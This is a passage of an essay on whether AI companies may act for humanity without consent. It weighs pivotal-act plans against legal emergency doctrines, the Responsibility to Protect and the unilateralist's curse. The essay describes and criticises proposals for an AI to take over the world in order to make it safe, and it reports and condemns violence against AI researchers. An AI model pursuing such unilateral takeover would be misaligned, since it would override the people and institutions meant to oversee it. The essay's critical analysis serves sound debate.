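Critch argued that a team with this plan is a threat to everyone else and will be treated as one. Rival companies and governments have reason to hurry, hide their work and refuse to cooperate. The plan also damages the team. People who have agreed to impose their will on the rest of the world have less reason to trust each other, and an organisation that expects a confrontation finds it harder to behave well in the meantime. These harms begin when the team adopts the plan, even if it never acts on it.

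Critch also thought the reasoning behind the plan was fallacious. Even if the world needs some way to stop dangerous AI projects, it doesn't follow that one AI company has to provide it by a single act. Researchers could demonstrate the danger, companies could share what they know, and governments could make and enforce the rules. In a later post he distinguished a pivotal act from a pivotal outcome, which many people and institutions could bring about together over a longer time.

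In this objection, Critch accepts that no legitimate body is preventing the catastrophe, but denies that the group must therefore act in place of one, because the group could use its abilities to help a legitimate body act. For example, the engineer who can open the sluice gates could instead drive to the mayor's house and help the mayor act.

In another post that October, Soares argued that even a clear warning would probably not change much, since a pandemic had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The comparison is reasonable, but governments have sometimes acted after a scare, as when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Someone who cites governments' failures to justify acting alone also needs to compare them with the likely failures of a small group. Soares thought the most likely result of trying to build AGI was that the builders would get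 it wrong and destroy everyone.

Soares and Yudkowsky have since come closer to Critch's position. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask governments to make an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. They changed their position mainly because they no longer expect anyone to make a safe AGI in time, and so no longer accept the premise that the group can prevent the catastrophe.

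### Whether the world needs fewer heroes

In the spring of 2025 Dai posted a reassessment of heroic responsibility on LessWrong. He began with a commenter cousin_it's point that if many people took heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Dai extended this to people with biased beliefs. Evolution shaped human minds to serve their own genes, he argued, so someone who sincerely wants to save the world may still reach conclusions that happen to increase their own power.

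Dai thought the idea, or an equivalent one that didn't come from Yudkowsky, was contributing to a race in which several labs were "essentially forcing the AI transition on humanity without consent or political legitimacy". Each lab thinks or says it is justified because it is trying to save the world. It also seemed to him that the idea would justify or even oblige Altman to fight back when OpenAI's board tried to fire him in November 2023, if Altman believed the board was interfering with the company's mission. Dai concluded that spreading an idea like this was irresponsible when overcoming bias is so hard and few people try.

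He offered little evidence that the idea had caused any of this. Money and prestige could explain most of the race without it. He also included any equivalent idea, which made his claim more plausible but nearly impossible to test. A commenter on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise thought that the record of heroic responsibility looked quite bad, even leaving out FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder said he was earning money to do good and went to prison for fraud. The commenter, who admitted to often adopting the attitude, thought it led people to take on more than they could manage.

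Pace replied to Dai that most powerful people are not taking heroic responsibility at all. His impression, for which he gave no evidence, was that Altman and Amodei wanted global power and influence, which he distinguished from taking responsibility for the world. He added that the founders of the big AI companies can't simply turn them off. A founder who came to think the company was bad for the world could spend years dismantling it, or leave and be replaced. Pace therefore thought starting such a company was irresponsible by default, even for someone confident of staying sane amid so much money. This is a strong point, because it is hard for founders to be answerable for a company they can no longer stop.

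Dai asked how anyone could tell the responsible from the power-hungry, and whether the difference mattered if power corrupted most people anyway. Pace suggested some signs. People motivated by responsibility turn down money and prestige, make sacrifices for ethical reasons, and stay with a problem long after others have given up. Power-seekers move to whatever cause is fashionable and work with whoever has power, regardless of that person's ethics. These signs are sensible, but they show up over a career, and the public would need to tell the two groups apart before a company builds superintelligence.

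Pace also denied that power corrupts most people, and named Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov as influential men whom it had not corrupted. Bacon is a poor example, because he lost his post as England's Lord Chancellor in 1621 after confessing to corruption. Watt's improvements to the steam engine changed the lives of millions of people who had no say in them. Petrov is the best example of the three. He was the Soviet officer who, in 1983, judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. Pace noted that a man in such a post has very constrained power, whereas someone with a billion dollars can use it for almost anything, and so attracts many people who want to influence how it is spent. Petrov's decision also left everyone as free as before, unlike any launch of a superintelligence.

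Dai also raised the example of Yudkowsky against Pace. Yudkowsky wrote the lesson about heroic responsibility, and he also first proposed building a friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe. Dai thought that if the inventor of the idea had misapplied it, someone should work out what went wrong. Pace answered that building AGI had not been an obvious route to power at the time, since it didn't promise billions of dollars or great prestige. That may clear Yudkowsky of seeking power, but it doesn't justify the plan, which was still to take over the world, even if for good reasons. Pace conceded that he had probably not settled whether people would predictably misuse the idea.

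Max H, in *All of Max H's Comments + Replies*, doubted that the heads of the big labs saw themselves as following Yudkowsky's idea, and thought that any who did had misunderstood it. Yudkowsky has written at length about respecting moral rules, especially when the stakes are high. In Max H's view, founding a lab to join a doomed race and then squabbling over control of the company is the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant. As for Altman, chief executives normally resist when a board tries to remove them, and they can do so legally and ethically without being heroes.

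Max H quoted Yudkowsky's fiction to show that the rules were always part of the idea. In a later story that Yudkowsky co-wrote, a character considers that his partner might share his goals but think he is mistaken about the facts, and so might betray him and see it as a kindness. This is very close to what an AI company would do if it overrode the public for the public's own good. In another passage, the same character's "deontology is not for sale at the price point of failure".

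That line gives less protection than Max H needs. According to the sentence before it, if the character commits to a drastic action, he will have estimated that it leads to victory. So he might still break his rules, though only for a plan he expects to succeed. Bias distorts exactly that kind of estimate, and the people racing to build superintelligence presumably expect to succeed. Even if Max H is right about what Yudkowsky meant, Dai's complaint was about how people would predictably use the idea, and authors can't prevent misreadings. Dai compared it to building an AI that is nominally safe but that people will predictably misuse.

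Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested keeping heroic responsibility but adding a limit, that heroes should refuse to do anything very harmful on balance from the point of view of some notable group, or follow some similar rule against acting alone on their own optimism. He conceded that this might be too subtle in practice. Applied strictly, the limit would stop the race to build superintelligence, because a notable group thinks it will probably kill everyone. It might also stop governments from banning superintelligence, since a ban would be very harmful from the point of view of sick people who hope for a cure. So the limit is hard to apply without first deciding what counts as leaving people alone.

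Dai answered that societies already have ways of limiting the damage done by biased or destructive people, including informed consent, boards and the separation of powers. In his view, heroic responsibility weakens all of them, because it implies that a hero should ignore the decision of a board or a judge if the job requires it. People who accept it also lose the moral standing to criticise others for doing the same. Greenblatt's limit would depend on each hero restraining himself, which nobody has tried on this scale. Dai thought it irresponsible to undermine institutions until there is evidence that such self-restraint works better.

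Greenblatt was sceptical that these institutions make much difference in the case of AI. What happened at OpenAI supports both his view and Dai's. The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board did not restrain the company, as Greenblatt would predict. But it failed because the people around it refused to accept its decision, and Dai wants to protect the habit of accepting such decisions.

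Another commenter objected that bad people will ignore Dai's warning, so good people gain nothing by heeding it. The commenter argued that Dai's reasoning would also require good people to give up rationality, since bad people can use that too. Dai replied that he wanted to preserve the norms that constrain bad people, not to warn them, and that those norms are weaker if good people claim exemptions.

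Dai's argument is an objection to the permission to override, not to the duty to try. Hermione could go back to McGonagall every day, write to the school governors and walk the younger girls to class without weakening any institution. The objection is stronger the more power the hero has, because a mistaken hero with a superintelligence would do far more damage than a mistaken pupil.

### Why responsibility is not a warrant for violence

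If high stakes permit a company to override everyone, someone who fears the company might conclude that the same stakes permit him to attack it. Participants in the exchange with Dai worried about this. One thought the lesson might be to avoid urging people too hard to act on whatever they believe is good, because somebody unstable will hear it and become radicalised. He mentioned the Zizians, a small group on the fringe of the same movement, some of whose members face murder charges. A commenter also reported that somebody on another forum had recently asked why people who think AI is harmful don't support killing AI researchers. The commenter thought this was because many people instinctively translate "work hard" as "do something violent". He wanted to reach people who would take the same message as a reason to study the problem and test a solution.

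CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, reports that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. According to the federal complaint, he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The journal places the case in a longer history of attacks over new technologies, in which people believe that a technology does concentrated harm, see no institution that will hear their complaint, and can identify someone to blame. This is a good reason to give people a real say over AI, but being denied a say doesn't entitle anyone to kill.

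Yudkowsky gave his reason for rejecting violence in 2008, before his novel. He argued that human brains are "corrupted hardware", because evolution made people feel most certain that breaking the rules is right when doing so would bring them power. He concluded that a person who calculates that a terrible act would save the world should distrust the calculation and keep to the rule. The commenter who worried about violence similarly suggested that people find it tempting because, in the distant past, organising it could take someone to the top of the tribe.

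Someone who objects that AI companies are risking people's lives without consent can't consistently kill a researcher, who hasn't consented either. The attacker also decides alone, based on his own estimate of the danger, what everyone else must live with, which is what he accuses the companies of doing.

Other arguments against violence concern its consequences. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns that attacks could distort for decades who chooses to work on AI, removing the people in the field who slow dangerous projects. It also disputes the view that there is nothing left to lose, arguing that even if extinction were 98% likely, raising the probability to 99% would be a catastrophic loss because it would halve humanity's chance of survival.

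In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that terrorism achieves less than nonviolence. He compares terrorism to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work no matter how many were killed. A commenter objected that the research on this question may be biased, since few academics would want to publish a finding that violent protest works. The objection is fair, so the case against violence shouldn't rest only on its record. Evidence that one assassination achieved its aim wouldn't give anyone the right to commit another.

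Yudkowsky has said that governments should enforce a treaty against superintelligence by military force if they must. A treaty is public, so everyone knows beforehand what it forbids, and the governments that enforce it answer for what they do. A man who appoints himself to save humanity gives no such notice and answers to nobody, though critics sometimes treat the attacker's position as the same as Yudkowsky's.

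## When a person may act for others without being asked

Doctors operate on unconscious strangers, neighbours repair the roofs of people who are away, and armies have crossed borders to stop massacres. Lawyers, diplomats and philosophers have worked out rules for when it is right to act unasked in such cases. These rules are a better guide to acting for humanity than heroic responsibility, because they limit what rescuers may do as well as giving them a reason to act.

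### The unconscious patient

On 30 June 1979 a car carrying Georgette Malette collided with a truck in Ontario. The crash killed her husband and left her unconscious and bleeding heavily. At the hospital, a nurse found a card in her purse, signed but not dated, in which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood transfusions under any circumstances. When her condition worsened, the doctor on duty, David Shulman, gave her blood anyway, and he continued after her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and might well have saved her life, but ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990).

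Without the card, Shulman would have done nothing wrong. The court quoted a standard textbook, which allows a doctor to treat a patient without consent when three things are true:

- The patient is unconscious or unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
- Waiting for her consent would put her at risk of serious injury or death.
- A reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

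This is presumed consent, though the court thought it more accurate to say that necessity excuses the doctor than that the patient has agreed. Either way, the doctor relies on an assumption about what she would want, which he can't do once he knows she would refuse.

Shulman argued that Malette's refusal was uninformed, since he had no chance to warn her that she might die. He added that she might have signed it under pressure from her family, or lost her faith since. The court answered that a doctor needs evidence for such doubts, and Shulman had none. The rule is similar in Victoria, Australia, where the Office of the Public Advocate tells doctors in *Emergency treatment* to treat patients without consent unless they know of a refusal.

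Even in an emergency, a doctor must ask a conscious patient for consent, according to the UK General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*. If the patient can't consent, the doctor may give only the treatment that is immediately necessary to save the patient's life or prevent a serious deterioration. If there are several options, the doctor should choose the one that least restricts the patient's rights and freedoms, "including their future choices". Once the patient has recovered enough to understand, the doctor must explain what happened and why, and discuss what to do next.

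### The absent neighbour

Roman lawyers had a rule, *negotiorum gestio* (the management of affairs), for people who looked after someone else's business unasked. According to Lorenzen's *The Negotiorum Gestio in Roman and Modern Civil Law*, it seems to go back to an edict about people who carried on lawsuits for absent friends. Another typical case was repairing an absent owner's dilapidated house.

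Many countries whose law descends from Roman law still have a version of the rule. Under the German Civil Code, someone who steps in must act as the owner's interests require, taking account of the owner's actual or probable wishes. They must tell the owner as soon as they reasonably can, and then wait for the owner's decision unless waiting is dangerous. They must also account for what they did and hand over anything they gained by it. In return, they can reclaim their expenses.

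Under the code, someone who acts to ward off an imminent danger to the owner is liable only for gross negligence or deliberate harm. But someone who should have realised that the owner didn't want help must pay for any damage, even if they took every care. Swiss law goes further and makes anyone who acts against the owner's known wishes liable even for accidents, unless they can prove that the accident would have happened anyway, according to the translation in droit-bilingue.ch's *Obligationenrecht*.

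Jansen (2012) warns in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* that the rule varies so much between countries that it would be misleading to speak of a single European institution. English and American law have no such general rule, and Lorenzen writes that someone who meddles there must normally pay for any damage and gains no rights. Jansen also describes a limit that matters for AI. From the eighteenth century, some lawyers explained the rule by the owner's presumed consent, and they confined it to preventing harm, because nobody has to put up with interventions that are "merely useful". On this view, a neighbour may stop a leak but may not install a better kitchen, even if the owner would come to like it.

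The intervener's motives make little difference to what the owner can claim. Jansen points out that owners need even more protection from selfish interveners than from well-meaning friends. A company that claimed to be managing humanity's affairs would therefore have to account to humanity for what it had done and, if the German rule applied, hand over whatever it had earned by doing it.

German law lets people ignore an owner's refusal in one situation, when the owner would otherwise fail to carry out in time a duty that the public interest requires or a legal duty to support someone. A passer-by may prop up a wall that is about to fall into the street, even if its owner forbids it. By analogy, this exception would help someone who wanted to make a dangerous AI project safe over the company's objections. It would not help the company much in overriding the public's objections, since people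 have no duty to accept a new technology.

### The Responsibility to Protect

A government that is killing its own people will refuse outside help for them. In 1994 the UN Security Council failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Five years later NATO bombed Yugoslavia, without the council's permission, to protect people in Kosovo. Critics condemned both the inaction and the bombing, and in 2000 Canada set up a commission to work out when states may intervene.

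The commissioners argued that every state has a responsibility to protect its people from mass killing and similar catastrophes. If it is unwilling or unable to do so, the responsibility passes to other states. In the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), they set six criteria for military action:

- **Just cause.** Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing is happening or about to happen.
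- **Right intention.** The main purpose is to stop the suffering. This is easier to believe if several states act together and the victims clearly support them.
- **Last resort.** The states have explored every peaceful option and have good reason to think that it would fail.
- **Proportional means.** They use the least force that will protect people.
- **Reasonable prospects.** They have a reasonable chance of success, and acting is unlikely to be worse than doing nothing.
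- **Right authority.** They ask the Security Council first. If it refuses or takes too long, they turn to the UN General Assembly or a regional organisation.

The government's refusal doesn't settle the matter, because the consent that counts is that of the people in danger. The commissioners wanted evidence that those people supported the intervention. They were less clear about what states should do if every authority failed to act. They warned the Security Council that concerned states might then "not rule out other means", but they were predicting what states might do, without giving them permission to do it.

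World leaders adopted a narrower version at a UN summit in 2005. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* includes the text, which covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Governments said they were ready to act together through the Security Council, case by case, when a state "manifestly" fails to protect its people. They did not agree on any rules for judging how states carry out this responsibility, and they left out the commission's criteria for using force, its request that the council's permanent members hold back their vetoes, and the other bodies that might act if the council didn't.

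The gap mattered in 2011, when states first used military force to apply the doctrine, in Libya, according to IDSA's *Libya And R2P*. That March, as Muammar Gaddafi's army advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China. NATO's air campaign lasted seven months and ended only after rebels captured and killed Gaddafi.

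Russia, China and several other states complained that NATO had used permission to protect civilians to change a government. *Libya* (2016), a report by the British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, largely agreed. It concluded that the threat to civilians had been smaller than ministers believed, and that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change. Even if civilians would not have been safe while Gaddafi's army was still fighting, as NATO's defenders could argue, the states that had abstained never agreed to a change of government, and nobody went back to ask them.

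Brazil proposed that the council monitor how states use the force it authorizes, but soon stopped pushing the idea. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning Syria's government, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya. Russia was Syria's ally and might have used its veto anyway, but the intervention in Libya gave governments a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse the next request. In *Responsibility to protect* (2025), the UN Secretary-General reported that vetoes often left the council paralysed and created perceptions of double standards.

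### Jonas's imperative

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas also wrote about responsibility, but he used the idea mainly to explain what people must not do. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier ethics had dealt with effects on people nearby, whereas modern technology could damage the conditions for human life. He proposed a new rule that people should act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

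Jonas accepted that every action is partly a bet, often with things that belong to others, and that nobody can live without making such bets. But he held that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity. In his view, a statesman may risk his whole nation in a war to save it from destruction but not to make it richer, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He thought that large technological gambles usually aim at improvement, not rescue, so this justification rarely applies to them. Because nobody can predict the distant effects of technology well, he wanted people to give more weight to forecasts of harm than to forecasts of benefit.

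Jonas had already applied similar reasoning to medicine. In a 1969 essay on human experiments, he called progress "an optional goal" and wrote that slower progress against disease would not threaten society, though it would be grievous for people whose illness had no cure yet. Bostrom's argument for superintelligence depends on rejecting this, and a dying patient would probably reject it too. But Jonas was discussing what researchers may do to other people to find a cure, not what patients may risk for themselves.

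Jonas's rule does not depend on consent. He thought philosophers could debate whether an individual has a right to suicide, but that humanity certainly has no such right, so even a unanimous vote could not permit a gamble with everyone's existence. This is much stricter than Häggström's requirement of a majority, and it assumes that there ought to be human beings in the future. Someone who takes a person-affecting view would not accept that assumption.

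The rule also needs a threshold, which Jonas didn't supply. Read literally, it would forbid an experiment with a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world. It also gives no clear answer when doing nothing could end humanity too, though the example of the statesman suggests that a desperate gamble is then allowed. So responsibility, as Jonas describes it, can justify action, but only to save humanity from something at least as bad as the gamble.

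### An asteroid and a cure

Doctors, neighbours and intervening states mostly have to meet the same five conditions. The danger must be imminent, there must be no time to ask, and the people they are helping must not be known to object. They must use the least intrusive means that will work, and account for their actions afterwards.

How much authority a rescuer needs depends on whom a mistake would harm. A doctor or neighbour who makes a mistake mostly harms the person they are trying to help. A state that drops bombs can kill bystanders, which is a good reason to make states seek a public body's approval before they use force, even in an emergency. People who act for humanity would be putting everyone at risk, so they should have to seek approval from whatever public body they can reach in time.

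Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit Earth in ten days, and one state has a rocket that might deflect it. Now suppose a company has built a superintelligence and wants to launch it to cure disease.

| Condition | State deflecting an asteroid | Company launching a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | Yes | For people who are dying, but not for humanity |
| No time to ask | No time for a world vote, but time to call other governments | There were years to ask while the company built it |
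| No known refusal | Almost certainly none | Polls suggest that many people would refuse |
| Least intrusive means | Yes, if nothing gentler would work | Only if safer AI and ordinary research would fail |
| Accounting afterwards | Yes, if anyone survives | Yes, if the launch goes well |

The state has a strong but imperfect case for deflecting the asteroid without being asked. To make the asteroid miss, the state would have to move it sideways by roughly the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometres, within ten days. That requires changing its speed by about 7 metres per second. When NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022, it changed that asteroid's speed by less than 3 millimetres per second. The state would therefore probably need a nuclear explosion, which a 1963 treaty bans in space, but hardly anyone would want it to obey the treaty and let the asteroid hit.

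But a weak push might only move the impact from one country to another. The people of the second country would then be like the farmer below the dam, whose land the engineer floods to save the town. Ten days is long enough to warn their government and call a meeting of the Security Council, so the state should do both, but it need not wait for an answer past the last useful launch date.

With more warning, the state would have less excuse for acting alone. In early 2025, astronomers briefly estimated about a 3% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032, before further observations ruled out an impact. If the asteroid had been on course to hit, governments would have had more than seven years to agree on a plan.

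### What the company's defender could say

As a defender of the company could point out, disease is as urgent as an asteroid for someone with a month to live. But most dying people are conscious for much of that time and can answer for themselves. A doctor may offer an experimental drug to a dying patient who wants to take the risk, but the company can't offer its launch only to those who want it. The emergency rule has never allowed a doctor to endanger other patients for the sake of one.

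During the years it spent building the system, the company could have tried to ask humanity through governments, courts and elections, though these are poor ways of asking. The defender might compare humanity to an unconscious patient because it has no way to answer. The comparison has some merit, since nobody could get everyone's consent, but a doctor can't assume that a patient is unconscious because she is hard to understand.

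It is harder to say whether people have refused. Most American adults in the 2025 survey wanted no superhuman AI until it was safe, if ever, but none of them signed an instruction like Malette's card. The absence of a signed refusal isn't enough for the company, though, because the emergency rule also requires that the patient would probably consent. The Ontario Court of Appeal allowed a doctor to presume this only if he had no reason to believe that the patient would decline. The polls give the company such a reason, at least for Americans. It has little evidence either way about everyone else, which isn't enough to presume their consent.

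The defender could then argue, as Shulman did, that the refusal is uninformed. This argument works better here than it did for him. Malette's refusal came from her religion, so no fact about blood loss would have changed it, whereas many people who oppose superintelligence do so because they think it is dangerous, and they might change their minds if they are wrong about that. But Shulman couldn't explain the risks to Malette because she was unconscious, while the company can explain them to anyone who will listen. If its evidence is good, it should expect to persuade people.

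A superintelligence is also not obviously the least intrusive way to cure disease, if less capable AI could find many of the same cures. The defender could answer that slower cures mean more deaths, but the General Medical Council also refers to the patient's future choices. A patient can stop taking a drug, whereas people might never be able to withdraw a superintelligence. If the launch killed everyone, there would be nobody left to hold the company to account. Jonas would reject the launch because of that possibility, since the company would be risking humanity's existence for the sake of an improvement.

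The defender's best answer is a different example. Suppose a reckless rival is about to launch a superintelligence that will probably kill everyone, no government will intervene, and only the company's own system can stop it. The danger is then too imminent for a vote, and almost nobody would object to being saved. Even Jonas might allow the risk. The company's case would be close to the state's if its claims about the rival were true and it had warned every government it could.

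A company that launched a superintelligence to stop a dangerous rival could do only what that required, just as a neighbour who stops a leak may not go on to redesign the kitchen. It would have to limit the system to that task, report to governments as soon as the danger had passed, and ask before using it for anything else, such as curing diseases. NATO had a Security Council mandate and critics watching it, yet it went further in Libya than several council members thought they had allowed, and a company with a superintelligence would have more power than NATO and no mandate.

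## What happens when many actors each trust their own judgement

An unconscious patient usually has only one doctor deciding whether to act, but several AI companies and governments could each sincerely decide that humanity needs them to act, and one mistaken decision is enough to affect everyone.

### The most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, cooling the whole world. This illustrates the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a step alone, the step is taken too often, because the most optimistic actor decides whether it happens.

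In 1859, many Australian landowners could have imported wild rabbits, and only one of them had to think it was harmless. Thomas Austin thought a few "could do little harm" and brought in a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

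Suppose a project is worth −1 to the world, where 0 means that it makes no difference. Each actor cares only about the common good but estimates the value with an error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above 0, which takes an error of more than +1. The probability of that, *p*, is about 16%. The chance that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is

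1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

which is 58% for five actors and 82% for ten. None of them is selfish, and on average their estimates are correct.

The result changes if the actors share information or make the same mistakes. The table applies the model to several such cases.

| How the actors decide | One actor | Five actors | Ten actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone, with independent errors | 16% | 58% | 82% |
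| Each acts alone, and half the variance in their errors has a common source | 16% | 41% | 54% |
| Each acts alone, and all overestimate the project by 1 on average | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| They take a majority vote, with independent errors | 16% | 3% | 0.2% |
| They pool their estimates and act on the average | 16% | 1% | 0.1% |

Pooling works because independent errors tend to cancel out. When errors have a common source, ten actors behave more like one, so the curse is weaker, but their agreement is also less reassuring. AI companies hire each other's staff and use similar methods, so they probably share many errors. They may also share a bias, because they all stand to gain from building. A vote wouldn't correct this bias. If a project's true value is -1 and five actors overestimate it by 1 on average, a majority will approve it half the time.

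### The same mathematics against vetoes

If the project is worth +1 and any of ten actors can block it, each will do so if its error is below −1, so at least one wrongly blocks it 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays dead. They also cite vetoes in the UN Security Council.

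So a universal veto would stop good projects as well as bad ones, even if everybody used it conscientiously, though a mistaken refusal is easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to proceed. But the calculation treats every refusal as an estimate of the common good. A patient who refuses surgery isn't estimating what is best for the world, and she doesn't lose her right to refuse because she might be wrong. The calculation is an objection to using vetoes to find out which projects are good, but it doesn't settle who has a right to refuse.

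### Discussing, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and suggest several ways to follow it. Under this principle, actors who can each take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts or blocks too often.

The actors could share their evidence and reasoning. But they may not know who the others are, the evidence may be dangerous to spread, and people often disagree even after hearing the same facts.

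An actor could also adjust its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what the project is probably worth if every other actor has looked at it and said no. Its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, the true values of projects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should then go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four actors follow this rule, their chance of launching a project worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. The rule is hard to apply because real actors seldom know how many others there are and can't easily express a project's value as a number.

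The actors could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide whether to act. Even a rule that only the tallest person may act would remove the unilateralist's curse, but obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote is more realistic. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines the next year. Deferring to national laws works less well for a technology that crosses borders, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

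Holding a vote requires deciding who gets to vote. The simplest option is to ask everyone who could carry out the project, but this leaves out people who could have acquired the ability and didn't because they thought the project was bad. That is a serious flaw in the case of AI, because someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence doesn't start a company to build it. A vote among the companies would mostly count people who had already decided in favour. The paper mentions the case for including everyone the project would affect, but leaves the question open.

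### Justified dissenters

A rule of deferring to the group could silence people who are right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who succeeded than those who did harm, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, in which case the unilateralist's curse may have done some good by offsetting that deference.

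The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. This is a fair complaint, because the model can't be used to identify who is mistaken in a particular case, and the lone actor may be the only one who is right. The case for deferring to the group is much stronger when an act leaves everyone else no choice afterwards. Ellsberg's leak gave voters, Congress and the courts information they could use as they liked, and so left the decision about the war to them. Austin's release of rabbits forced other Australians to live with them.

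### Messages to extraterrestrials

Radio messages to other stars are a good test of these ideas because anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can send one, nobody can call it back, and everyone on Earth could suffer if something hostile received it.

In November 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a three-minute message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that revealing Earth's existence and location was very hazardous. Later senders chose nearer targets. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio engineer, led several transmissions from Crimea between 1999 and 2008. In 2008 NASA sent a Beatles song towards the North Star, and the makers of Doritos transmitted an advertisement.

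In 2015 scientists and others, including Elon Musk, signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent another message to extraterrestrials. Two years later METI International, an American organisation that promotes such messages, helped send one from Norway to a planet about 12 light years away. The earliest possible reply would arrive around 2042.

Few rules govern sending messages to aliens, and no treaty requires a sender to consult anyone first. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted a declaration that asks anyone who detects an alien signal not to reply before international consultations. The declaration is voluntary and does not cover first messages.

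The senders argue that any civilisation able to reach Earth could already detect its radar and television signals, so one more message adds little danger. Critics answer that a beam aimed at a single star is much stronger than stray signals. Zaitsev also argued that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything. The problem with vetoes recurs here, because if every observatory had to agree before any could transmit, Earth would stay silent even if contact would be good.

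The danger of sending messages to extraterrestrial civilizations is probably tiny, but nobody can measure it, and the decision has gone to whoever worried least. Some astronomers held back for safety, but others sent messages anyway. Those who sent one in 2017 could tell from a 2015 statement of concern that they were at the optimistic end of opinion, which was a reason to trust their own estimate of the risk less.

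### "Someone worse will"

Musk also signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and started an AI company the same year. The unilateralist's curse doesn't explain this kind of behaviour, because in the model an actor that thinks a project is harmful stays out. People who think the race to build superintelligence is dangerous often join it anyway, on the ground that if they don't build it, someone worse will. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

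1. If this company stops, others will build the technology almost as soon.
2. The others would build it less carefully or use it for worse ends.
3. The world is safer with this company in the race than without it.
4. No agreement to slow down or stop is available.
5. So this company may build it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if one company doesn't build it, others will "do so nearly as fast", and that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because governments will soon be able to use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale.

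Companies can use the argument to defend almost anything. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on whatever data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

The premise that others would build it almost as soon is plausible for rival American companies, though stopping would still delay it somewhat. The premise is less certain for countries. *America First*, a 2026 essay, claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. Amodei himself wanted to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips so that democracies would gain a few years' lead, which they could "spend" on building more carefully. If that plan works, a democracy can delay somewhat without losing the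 race.

Whether the others would be worse depends on the kind of danger. It matters enormously who controls a system that does what its owner wants. But if nobody can control the system, only the builders' care matters, and it makes little difference whether they worked for a democracy or a dictatorship.

### Whether it can be true of every company

Amodei bases the premise that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He denies that the term means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

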